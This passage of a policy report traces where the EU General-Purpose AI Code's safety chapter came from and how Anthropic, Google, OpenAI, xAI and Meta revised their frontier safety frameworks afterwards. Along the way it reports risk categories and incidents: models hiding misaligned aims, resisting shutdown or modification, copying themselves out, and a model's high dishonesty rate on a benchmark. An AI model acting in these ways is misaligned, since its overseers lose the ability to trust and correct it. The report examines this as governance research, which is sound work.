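| IV | Follow set procedures if a model crosses a threshold and, in the extreme, do not develop or release it | Measure 4.2 on whether to proceed |
| V | Keep improving assessments, thresholds and safeguards | Measure 1.3 on reviewing and updating the framework |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Commitment 8, with its four roles |
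| VII | Be open to the public, and share more with governments | Commitments 7 and 10, under which the AI Office gets full reports and the public gets summaries where necessary |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and the framework | Measure 1.1, on whether outsiders influence the decision to proceed |

The chapter's borrowing from paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments is documented. The second draft, published by the European Commission, included a measure requiring companies to state, "in alignment with" the commitments, whether governments or other outsiders have a say in releasing a model, and it cited the paragraph by number. The final text keeps the requirement without the citation. For the other paragraphs, the evidence is that the chapter resembles them and came later, which is still fairly strong given how many elements match.

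The Seoul text is much less detailed than the chapter and has no regulator to enforce it. It names no particular risks and sets no deadlines after the French summit. A company could meet paragraph II with any threshold it could explain and check. However, the Seoul commitment to openness is broader. Companies promised to publish their frameworks and be transparent about how they applied them, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. The chapter gives a regulator access to the full documents but requires publication only where necessary, which weakens the public's claim to see them.

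The Seoul commitments came first and reached many countries, which makes European influence harder to trace. A set of Chinese industry commitments from December 2024, for example, used them as a model. The Seoul companies defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities in nearly the same words. Both definitions are older than the Code, so finding the phrase in a foreign law is not evidence that the chapter influenced that law.

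### How much of the draft had a precedent

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists industry best practice and providers' experience among its sources. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) tried to establish how far the draft overlapped with company practice. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for passages relevant to each measure in the draft's sixteen safety commitments (II.1 to II.16). These documents included safety frameworks and model cards, which describe a model and its tests. For most of the measures, they found relevant quotes from at least five companies.

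This makes it hard to argue that the chapter was a foreign imposition on the industry. It is weaker evidence of what companies were doing. Stelling and colleagues warned that their comparison did not indicate legal compliance, and a relevant quote may be a firm promise, a vague intention or a description of a single test. A measure could also meet the threshold of five companies, out of more than a dozen, while most of the industry had published nothing on it.

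Several companies published their first frameworks around the Seoul deadline of February 2025. Two drafts of the Code were already public by then, so either could have influenced the other. Anthropic's 2023 policy and the Seoul text predate those drafts, so they matter more here than the number of matches between the chapter and company frameworks.

Some of the chapter's requirements look new compared with those two texts. Anthropic planned to disclose incidents to other laboratories, subject to legal and security limits, but neither text set deadlines for reporting them to a regulator. Neither required a company to estimate the probability of harm, hand over random samples from its tests, or search for independent evaluators before each release. The Seoul companies committed only to considering results from outside evaluations "as appropriate". The drafters took much of their approach to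 risk management from the industry, and most of what they added helps regulators and other outsiders check a company's reasoning.

The drafters had wanted to add more, and their second draft contained dozens of potential performance indicators with numerical targets. No such targets appear in Anthropic's policy or the Seoul commitments. Under one indicator, a company testing for the highest risk tier would spend 75% as many engineering hours on bringing out a model's dangerous abilities as on its largest project outside safety. Under another, 80% of the evaluations for that tier would be state of the art. The third draft dropped all the indicators. The drafters told stakeholders not to expect them back and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

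The chapter changed further between March and July 2025, when its safety commitments went from sixteen to ten. A promise not to retaliate against workers who report risks to the authorities was a separate commitment in the third draft, but is one example of a healthy risk culture in the final chapter.

### Older sources: risk management and EU law

Some of what the chapter shares with company frameworks is older than either. In the second draft, the drafters explained that their primary goal for the passages on identifying, analysing and evaluating risk was to match existing risk-management standards. That draft also attributes the roles in Commitment 8 to the Three Lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. Any company can use the institute's guidance, so finding similar roles in a company's framework is weak evidence that the chapter took them from there.

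SaferAI, the organisation that Campos founded, set out a scheme very similar to the chapter's in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (February 2025). Campos, Papadatos and their co-authors argued that company frameworks lacked the rigour of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They proposed that developers identify risks (partly through open-ended testing and risk modelling), analyse them against quantitative thresholds, treat them, and assign clear responsibility for the whole process. The Code's second draft had much the same sequence two months earlier, so the drafters cannot have first found it in the paper. More likely, both drew on the same tradition. SaferAI was also stricter about numbers than the chapter.

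The drafters also drew on sources outside companies for their list of risks. In the second draft, one criterion for selecting risks was whether major international documents recognised them. The drafters gave as examples the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, reports from the United Nations and the OECD, and the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, also chaired one of the Code's working groups.

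Much of the rest came from EU law. The drafters adopted the term "management body" in line with its use in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and took the precautionary principle from the EU treaties. The chapter's incident deadlines of two, ten and 15 days were already in Article 73 of the AI Act, which sets them for providers of high-risk AI systems, a separate category of products. The drafters added only the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, so a foreign text with the other three could have copied them from either the AI Act or the chapter.

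### One measure from company text to final text

The chapter's rules on protecting a model's weights show how the drafting changed an idea that began in a company. For level 3 models, Anthropic promised in 2023 to make its security good enough that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and that states could not do so without significant expense. It counted terrorists, hacker groups and industrial spies as non-state attackers, but not the ten or so groups with resources like a state's. Anthropic had to have the measures in place before it trained such a model. It had developed them in consultation with researchers who were writing a then forthcoming RAND report.

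*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states at SL5. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The companies that made safety commitments in Seoul that same month promised only "robust security controls" for unreleased weights.

The second draft, from December 2024, made RAND's scale the standard. It required security "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" for every model with systemic risk, and encouraged companies that expected attacks by states to aim for SL4 or above. The drafters said they expected feedback on the level they had chosen. The third draft, from March 2025, raised the requirement slightly to "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and made higher goals part of the commitment, leaving the details to the measures.

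The final text, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, no longer mentions SL3 and leaves each company to define its own Security Goal. It still cites RAND's report as an example of guidance with which a company may compare its security in the Model Report. The level of attacker has hardly changed, though, because the glossary defines "non-state external threats" the way RAND defines the outside attackers that SL3 should stop, with euros in place of dollars. The security baseline therefore cannot serve as a marker, at least for a text that gives the attackers' budget in dollars.

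Removing the label also loosened the measure. A company must now be able to stop a certain kind of attacker, but it need not follow RAND's detailed recommendations for SL3. Whether it must protect against states depends on which attackers it expects, whereas Anthropic had promised to make theft expensive even for states. The second draft had also covered "unreleased algorithmic insights", the research secrets that would help a rival build a similar model, but the final security appendix concentrates on the weights. The drafters also replaced frequent reviews by an accredited third party with regular external reviews "as appropriate", with the stated aim of making up for inadequate expertise inside the company.

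The final text is stronger in other ways. Companies must isolate their models so that the models cannot copy themselves out, and must look for signs of tampering with the training data, neither of which is in the second draft's list of security measures. The draft's regular check on who has access to the weights must now happen at least every six months. The chapter also covers more models than Anthropic's promise did. Anthropic reserved this degree of protection for models at level 3, while the chapter applies it to any model with systemic risk unless a more capable one is already free to download. For a company with weak security, the chapter is a large step up from the Seoul commitments, but its minimum for protection against state attackers is lower than the one Anthropic set itself in 2023.

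### Who decides what counts as state of the art

Methods change faster than the Code, so the drafters could not specify the best one for every test and safeguard. They relied instead on three terms defined in the glossary. "Best practice" is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk at a given time. "State of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and it may rest on best practice, the state of the art, or something even newer.

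On one reading, the companies set the standard by which the AI Office will judge them. Best practice is defined as whatever they accept, and the drafters expected only 5 to 15 of them. The state of the art goes beyond best practice, but much of the most advanced research takes place inside the same companies, which choose what to publish. If several of them relaxed their policies together, best practice would fall, and the state of the art could fall too. The second draft had made the comparison with competitors explicit, as one of its indicators was whether a company's framework was "comparable in rigor, breadth, and depth" to those of providers with similar risks.

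The text can also be read more strictly, as requiring leading companies to keep improving as well as slower ones to catch up. On this reading, a company cannot defend an outdated test by showing that its competitors still use it. That would establish best practice at most, and the chapter requires model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The forefront of research includes work by universities, non-profits and government institutes. Once one developer demonstrates and publishes a better method, the others have to take account of it, because they must keep their frameworks up to date. According to the chapter's first recital, appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk by simpler means. The AI Office can also ask a company to justify its choice of methods.

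The chapter is stricter about how companies measure a risk than about what they do in response. It requires the state of the art for the framework, model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates. For risk tiers, safety margins and safeguards, it requires only what is appropriate. The third draft was stricter and also called for state-of-the-art safety and security mitigations. The final version matches what a supervisor could realistically enforce. The AI Office can compare a company's tests with published research and find them out of date, but there is no comparable literature to prove that a company has set a risk tier too high.

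The drafters also removed the only outside judge they had proposed. In the second draft, an evaluation method counted as state of the art if "the majority of AI safety researchers" would accept it as among the best indicators. That test would have been awkward to apply, since nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers or polls them on methods, but it placed the decision outside the companies. The final glossary lets providers judge what counts as best practice and doesn't specify who judges the state of the art.

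## The American companies that signed, and what changed in their frameworks

If the safety chapter has changed how American developers manage risk, the change should be easiest to find among the companies that signed the whole Code. The American signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER. The European Commission's undated list, which it updates as it confirms new signatures, has 21 names. The others are Canada's Cohere, and AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

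The safety chapter has no practical effect on most of these companies, because they do not make models with systemic risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks as of December 2025, including only six of the 21 full signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI was not among them, although it had promised a framework at Seoul. The count is only a rough guide to how many signatories make models with systemic risk, since a company can publish a framework without making such a model, or make one and keep its framework private.

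### What the companies said about signing

Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign the code, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* reported that OpenAI had also committed by then, while Microsoft was only likely to sign.

Anthropic gave transparency as its main reason for signing. It argued that developers should have to document how they identify, assess and reduce risks, and wrote that the frameworks required by the Code "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". Its reservation was about flexibility, because the industry was still working out how to assess the risks the Code covers. Anthropic wanted bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to play a critical part in setting common practices.

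OpenAI also claimed some of the credit, writing in *A Primer on the EU AI Act* that its published evaluations and outside testing had helped to inform a "workable Code of Practice based on industry best practices". A year after the Code was published, the company was still asking for rules that were pragmatic, proportionate and based on risk.

Both companies presented the Code as a version of what they already did, which is largely true but also convenient for a company under supervision. The documents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published since July 2025 allow a partial check of this claim. The drafters had named these companies' models as examples of models the chapter covers.

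| Company | Last version before the Code | Published since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (14 May 2025) | Frontier Compliance Framework (19 December 2025); Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (24 February 2026) and four revisions, up to version 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 (4 February 2025) | Version 3.0 (22 September 2025); version 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
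| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) |

Anthropic and OpenAI did not hurry to revise their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025), which compared company frameworks with the Code's measures, still used the versions that both companies had written before the Code. Only Google had produced a new one by then.

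### The return of manipulation

Harmful manipulation was the only one of the four risks every signatory must assess that most company frameworks lacked in mid-2025. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked categories that April. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) summarises Google's February policy as dealing with misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides that its aims differ from its developer's.

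Google added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, about ten weeks after the Commission published the Code. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the new threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes situations. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google called the category "harmful manipulation", which is also the chapter's term. The update also covered models that might stop people from shutting them down or modifying them, which is close to the chapter's definition of loss of control.

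Google DeepMind (2025) attributed the update to its work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice, and presented the manipulation threshold as an extension of its own research. These reasons, none of which concerns Europe, may well be true, but they do not explain why Google chose this risk and this name just after both had become part of a code it had signed. Google also had plenty of time to prepare, since manipulation was already on the drafters' list in December 2024.

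The evidence of borrowing is clearer for OpenAI. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the same four risks as the chapter: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its definitions of the first two follow Appendix 1 of the chapter almost word for word, including the phrase "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". OpenAI confirms the link by stating that the document serves as the public summary of the framework it must have under the Code.

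OpenAI defines three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, the new category, and calls its approach there "exploratory". It does not yet estimate the probability and severity of harm from manipulation, as it does for the other three risks. It thinks monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. That is reasonable, because the harm depends heavily on who uses the model and how many people they reach. But Measure 4.1 requires tiers for all four specified risks, so OpenAI falls short of the chapter here unless its confidential framework contains tiers for manipulation. Google has set one level for manipulation, which it also labels exploratory.

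Anthropic seems to have done the same, but later. Its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes the company's new Frontier Compliance Framework as covering cyber offence, the four types of weapon, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic was saying that the framework also covered harmful manipulation. It may have added manipulation in between, or it may have left it out of the 2025 announcement because California's law does not cover it. Either way, European rules are the most likely reason for including it. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy still has no threshold for manipulation.

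### Other borrowed features

The remaining markers appear unevenly across the three companies' main public documents of 2026, which the table compares. The table leaves out Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which serves a different purpose from the company's voluntary policy.

| Marker | OpenAI (Frontier Governance Framework) | Google (version 3.1) | Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0) |
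|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached | No | No | No |
| Exemption for weaker models | "Similarly safe or safer", with a reference to the Code | Own test of whether a new version is materially more capable | No |
| Four risk roles | Names who has oversight for EU purposes | General statement that responsibilities are allocated | Own roles, including a Responsible Scaling Officer |
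| Harmful manipulation beside the other three risks | Yes | Yes, with misalignment in place of loss of control | No |
| Security baseline | No figures | No figures, but the same two kinds of attacker | No figures |
| Incident deadlines in days | No | No | No |
| Five samples; 20 or 30 business days | No | No | No |

OpenAI took more from the chapter than these markers show. Its framework uses the Code's vocabulary throughout and extends the term "systemic risk" to cover the catastrophic risks that California regulates. Four of its security headings, from the protection of unreleased weights to "security assurance", match parts of the chapter's Appendix 4, in the same order. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the Model Reports for its most capable models need updating, with the same exceptions as the chapter.

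Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has subtler traces of the Code, which Google never names. Google promises an early review if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". Measure 1.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) has the same test in nearly the same words. Google's glossary also defines frontier models as displaying "significant generality" and having "high-impact capabilities", both terms from the AI Act. Any one of these phrases could be a lawyer's habit, but together they make it very likely that someone at Google revised the text with the European documents at hand.

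The Code's influence is most concrete in security. Earlier versions of Google's framework recommended RAND's SL2 for models with dangerous misuse capabilities. Version 3.1 introduced a "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against "insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors", the two kinds of attacker that every signatory's Security Goal must cover. Google's examples include background checks and searching training data for signs of tampering, both of which are also in the chapter. Like the Code, Google's framework takes its goals from RAND without adopting RAND's detailed list of controls.

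Google credits sources other than the Code. A footnote lists British government guidance, METR, the Frontier Model Forum and policies by Anthropic and OpenAI, including Anthropic's page on compliance with California's law. Such acknowledgements may not reveal every influence, however, since a company may prefer to present a worldwide policy as its own.

None of the three documents contains the chapter's arbitrary numbers. This hardly matters for OpenAI, which names the Code. The missing forecasts are more interesting, because the chapter places them in the framework itself. OpenAI could have given them to the AI Office but left them out of its public summary. If so, Europe has obtained the forecasts without making it normal to publish them.

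### Whether to go ahead when the risk is unacceptable

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a counterpart to Measure 4.2, the chapter's rule against proceeding when risks are unacceptable. In May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

Anthropic withdrew that commitment in version 3.0, seven months after announcing that it would sign the Code. Citing a collective action problem, it argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it recommended to the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological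 misuse as a commitment, but made security strong enough to stop most state attackers, roughly RAND's SL4, a recommendation.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will wait until its own protections match theirs. In other situations, it will explain in a regular Risk Report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. If its justification relies heavily on competitors posing similar dangers, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

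How much Anthropic gave up is debatable. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection, as Williams and Freund pointed out in their GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, made much the same point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund nevertheless thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

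The change is evidence against a strong Brussels effect. The chapter's central rule is that a company must not proceed when the risk is unacceptable, and Anthropic removed its own version of that rule from its worldwide policy after agreeing to follow Europe's. This does not necessarily breach the Code, because Anthropic left regulatory duties to separate documents and the chapter lets a company choose its own criteria for acceptable risk. Measure 4.2 also covers development, so Anthropic cannot avoid the rule simply by building a model in California that it means to sell in Europe. But the public can no longer cite Anthropic's main safety policy to hold it to the rule.

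OpenAI brought its framework closer to the chapter. The company now says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce that risk. It also documents the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold, which the chapter also requires in Model Reports. The framework covers internal use in only some cases, mainly where a model might get around human oversight.

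Google's version 3.1 adds a final step called "risk acceptance determination", which resembles Commitment 4 but is more permissive in two respects. First, for misuse, Google requires its deployment safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before external release, but explicitly not before internal use or further development. Second, Google takes other public models into account, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if they are similarly capable and have few safeguards. A company could defend this under the chapter as one of its acceptance criteria, but it lets the least careful developer influence what everyone else considers acceptable. Anthropic's concern about competitors leads to the same problem.

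### Documents for regulators and policies for the world

Google put its changes into a single framework for all its frontier models, so the higher security level and the addition of manipulation apply outside the EU as well as within it. These are the clearest examples among the three companies of European requirements spreading beyond their legal reach, although the text leaves Google considerable discretion. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, welcomes the decision not to create a separate compliance document and finds the new version stronger overall. It criticises the governance section because Google does not say there who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

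Anthropic and OpenAI separated compliance from their voluntary policies. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's law "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy still sets out its view of best practice. Anthropic confirmed in July 2026 that it has kept this division in later versions. On its page about voluntary commitments, it relates its risk assessment work to the Seoul commitments and the G7's code of conduct, but does not mention the EU's Code.

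OpenAI (2026) likewise described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the new document addresses specific legal obligations. OpenAI therefore covers persuasion again in its compliance document but has not restored it as a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework.

Even in the Frontier Governance Framework, some commitments apply only in the EU. The rules on updating Model Reports cover only models subject to the AI Act. The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", while a different company in the group is responsible for compliance in California. The tiers and the rule on unacceptable risk are not limited by jurisdiction. OpenAI may have found it simpler to assess each model once, as the theory of the Brussels effect predicts, and then handle the paperwork separately for each jurisdiction.

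On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained the power to fine it, OpenAI published its fullest account of how its practices fit the Code. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) lists the company's testing before release, its published system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks), its network of outside testers, its public document on how its models should behave, and its work with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. OpenAI described most of this as work it had done "for years".

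The statement does not go through the chapter's measures or identify a practice that OpenAI changed to comply. Its most specific European example is a plan from May 2026 to give European cyber agencies and critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models for defence. That may be valuable, but it resembles a partnership programme more than anything in the ten commitments. OpenAI also refers customers to the Frontier Governance Framework for its safety practices on its AI Act help page.

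Anthropic's Risk Reports, which explain why the company considers it right to proceed, are harder to classify. Williams and Freund judged them broadly consistent with what the Code and California's law require companies to report. Unlike a Model Report, a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models at once and comes out every three to six months instead of with each release. It also covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic publishes the reports with redactions, so anyone can read a version of the reasoning that, under the chapter, goes largely to the AI Office. Anthropic may have decided to publish something it already had to write for regulators, but it said it wanted to make up for its weaker commitments with more openness.

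### What else could explain the changes

The most obvious alternative explanation for the changes is California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and also requires large developers to publish a framework. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework less than two weeks before that date and named California in the title of the announcement, so the document would almost certainly exist without the Code. OpenAI's framework takes its threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from California's law and its four risks from the Code. OpenAI published it five months after the California law took effect and two months before European enforcement began, which suggests that Europe had more influence on the timing.

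The clearest evidence for telling the two explanations apart is harmful manipulation, which California's law does not cover and which Google added to its framework more than three months before that law took effect. The same is true of the phrase "similarly safe or safer". The two influences cannot be separated for the general structure of a framework, with its thresholds, safeguards and regular reviews, because both laws drew on company practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the American state measures that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice.

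The companies would also have revised their frameworks without the Code. Google published its four versions about seven to nine months apart, with no break in the pattern around July 2025. Anthropic had issued four versions before the Code and has issued five since. An update after signing is therefore almost no evidence that the Code prompted it. The content of the changes matters more, and several of the largest had nothing to do with the Code. In version 3.0, for example, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories, although the chapter requires signatories to assess both.

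Because some information is confidential, the chapter's effect may be larger than public documents show. OpenAI describes its public document as a summary. The company records its risk assessments in a Model Report and publishes details in system cards, but outsiders cannot tell how much it leaves out. A signatory might have hired independent evaluators for longer, tightened its security or started forecasting its next risk tier without announcing it. Such changes could affect models worldwide but would be of limited use to a foreign government or a smaller developer, which cannot copy a practice that only the company and the AI Office have seen.

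## xAI's partial signature and Meta's refusal

Two of the largest American developers did not sign the whole Code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed none of the Code. The AI Act still binds both companies if they offer the most advanced models in the EU. If signing changes how a company manages risk, xAI's policies should have come closer to the chapter's requirements after July 2025, and Meta's should have changed less in that direction or not at all.

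Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He complained that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not name any of these measures or distinguish between the Code's three chapters.

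xAI did distinguish between them. On 31 July it said that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety chapter, as reported by Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. The European Commission notes that xAI must show that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules by "alternative adequate means", just as Meta must for everything.

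The US government also objected to the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 1 August that the administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that companies could decline, but they were under some pressure to sign because, according to Bertuzzi, signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The accusation was about how the Commission treated American firms and is not evidence that the administration found fault with the chapter's methods. It does, however, make American officials less likely to credit the chapter if they borrow from it.

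### xAI's framework before and after signing

xAI was already working on a safety framework when it signed. In a draft from February, xAI (2025) covered two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and promised an update within three months. The update took six. xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August, less than three weeks after announcing that it would sign the chapter.

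The August framework shows almost no sign of the chapter's influence. It keeps the draft's two risk categories. Malicious use includes weapons and cyberattacks, but the framework omits harmful manipulation. It also has no risk tiers and no forecasts of when a model will reach one. xAI assigns "risk owners" but does not describe the chapter's four roles. Many of its promises are qualified with "may", including those on sharing information with outside testers and on shutting down a dangerous system.

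Instead of tiers, xAI set two conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. Both conditions are measurable, as the chapter requires of tiers, but they measure different things from a tier. The first tests whether a model refuses dangerous questions, so a model that could help design a pathogen would pass if it refused reliably. A model that lied 49% of the time would meet the second condition.

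xAI exceeded the second limit almost at once. The following week it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. That could justify a separate limit for programming models, but xAI did not directly acknowledge that it had missed the limit it had just set. The chapter expects companies to record such breaches, and the reasons for them, when they review their frameworks.

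On 30 December, two days before California's law on frontier AI took effect, xAI (2025) issued a new version of its framework that cited the law by name. xAI replaced its own definition of a catastrophe, which started at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with California's, which has a lower threshold for casualties. The two risk categories and the two release conditions stayed the same. The new version also allowed xAI to release a model despite a poor benchmark result if the expected benefits outweighed the risks. Five months after xAI signed the chapter, its framework still did not mention the Code.

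The next version took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the Commission gained the power to fine developers. This time xAI (2026) adopted the chapter's four specified risks, used the term "systemic risk" throughout, and credited the chapter in two footnotes. The framework's list of evidence to collect follows Commitment 3 almost item by item, from web searches and incident databases to interviews with members of the public. xAI also has a documented Security Goal, which covers state-sponsored attackers as well as the insiders and non-state attackers that the chapter requires it to cover.

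The most important change is that xAI now says it will develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, which closely follows the wording of the rule in Measure 4.2. It has also dropped the clause about benefits outweighing a poor result.

But xAI also removed the most specific parts of its earlier frameworks, including both numerical release conditions and the names of the benchmarks. xAI says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" without saying what they are. It also dropped its description of working with government bodies, non-profits and private testing firms to find the steps at which to block an attacker. It does not commit to using independent evaluators. It will review the framework "periodically", whereas the chapter requires a review at least every 12 months.

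The version of the framework that xAI gives the AI Office may contain tiers, forecasts and plans for outside testing. The public version is now worded more like the chapter but is harder to check. Vague limits are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. But xAI had published two figures that outsiders could compare with its results, which is how they noticed the problem with Grok Code Fast 1.

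Some of the changes probably had little to do with Europe, since the models' growing abilities would have been reason enough for them. In August 2025, xAI considered its models worse at hacking than a human professional and relied on basic refusals to prevent misuse. By June 2026, it thought frontier models could give attackers meaningful help, and it listed hacking tests, special training, filters and monitoring as safeguards.

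### Grok and EU regulators

In July 2025, before xAI had signed any part of the code, Grok posted comments that caused concern in Europe and drew criticism from politicians and civil-society groups. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who co-led the negotiations on the AI Act, said the episode illustrated the systemic risks the Act was meant to reduce, according to CADE's *EU urges stronger AI oversight after Grok controversy*.

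A more serious case began that winter, when users of the social network X found that its built-in AI, Grok, would undress real people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. On 8 January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents on Grok until the end of the year (Reuters, *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*, 2026). X promised changes to Grok, and the Commission said it would use all its powers under the Digital Services Act if they did not work (Foo, *EU will carefully assess X's promised changes to Grok, spokesperson says*, 2026).

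The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still open in early December.

This does not test the safety chapter, because it concerns X's duties as a platform under the Digital Services Act. That law also requires companies to assess "systemic risks", but it uses the term for risks from very large online platforms, and the duty applies to X whether or not xAI signed the Code. The images also fall outside the four risks that every signatory of the chapter must assess, so xAI would have had to decide for itself whether they met the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk. The EU has since amended the AI Act to ban AI "nudification" tools. The ban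 took effect in December 2026 and is separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

The case does show how much can depend on what a company chooses to assess. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a possible risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The safety chapter also relies on companies to assess themselves, although the AI Office sees the full reasoning. Vergnolle cites a press report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, xAI would have struggled to meet Commitment 8, which requires adequate staff for managing systemic risk.

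Much less is public about xAI's dealings with the AI Office. In August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the Commission had sent formal requests to some developers of the most advanced models, but she did not name them (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it had received one. The inquiries that Constantin (2026) described in *AI must remain under human direction* concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

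### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis. The chapter relies heavily on words such as "appropriate", signing does not guarantee compliance with the Act, and the AI Office will review the text at least every two years. Meta also had a particular reason to worry. The chapter may require a company to restrict or recall a model whose risks become unacceptable, but Meta has released the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, and it cannot recall the copies people have made. Kaplan did not make this argument, though it is more concrete than anything in his statement.

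Refusing to sign still leaves Meta with uncertainty, because the Act itself is vaguer than the Code. Meta is freer to choose its own methods but has less assurance that the Commission will accept them.

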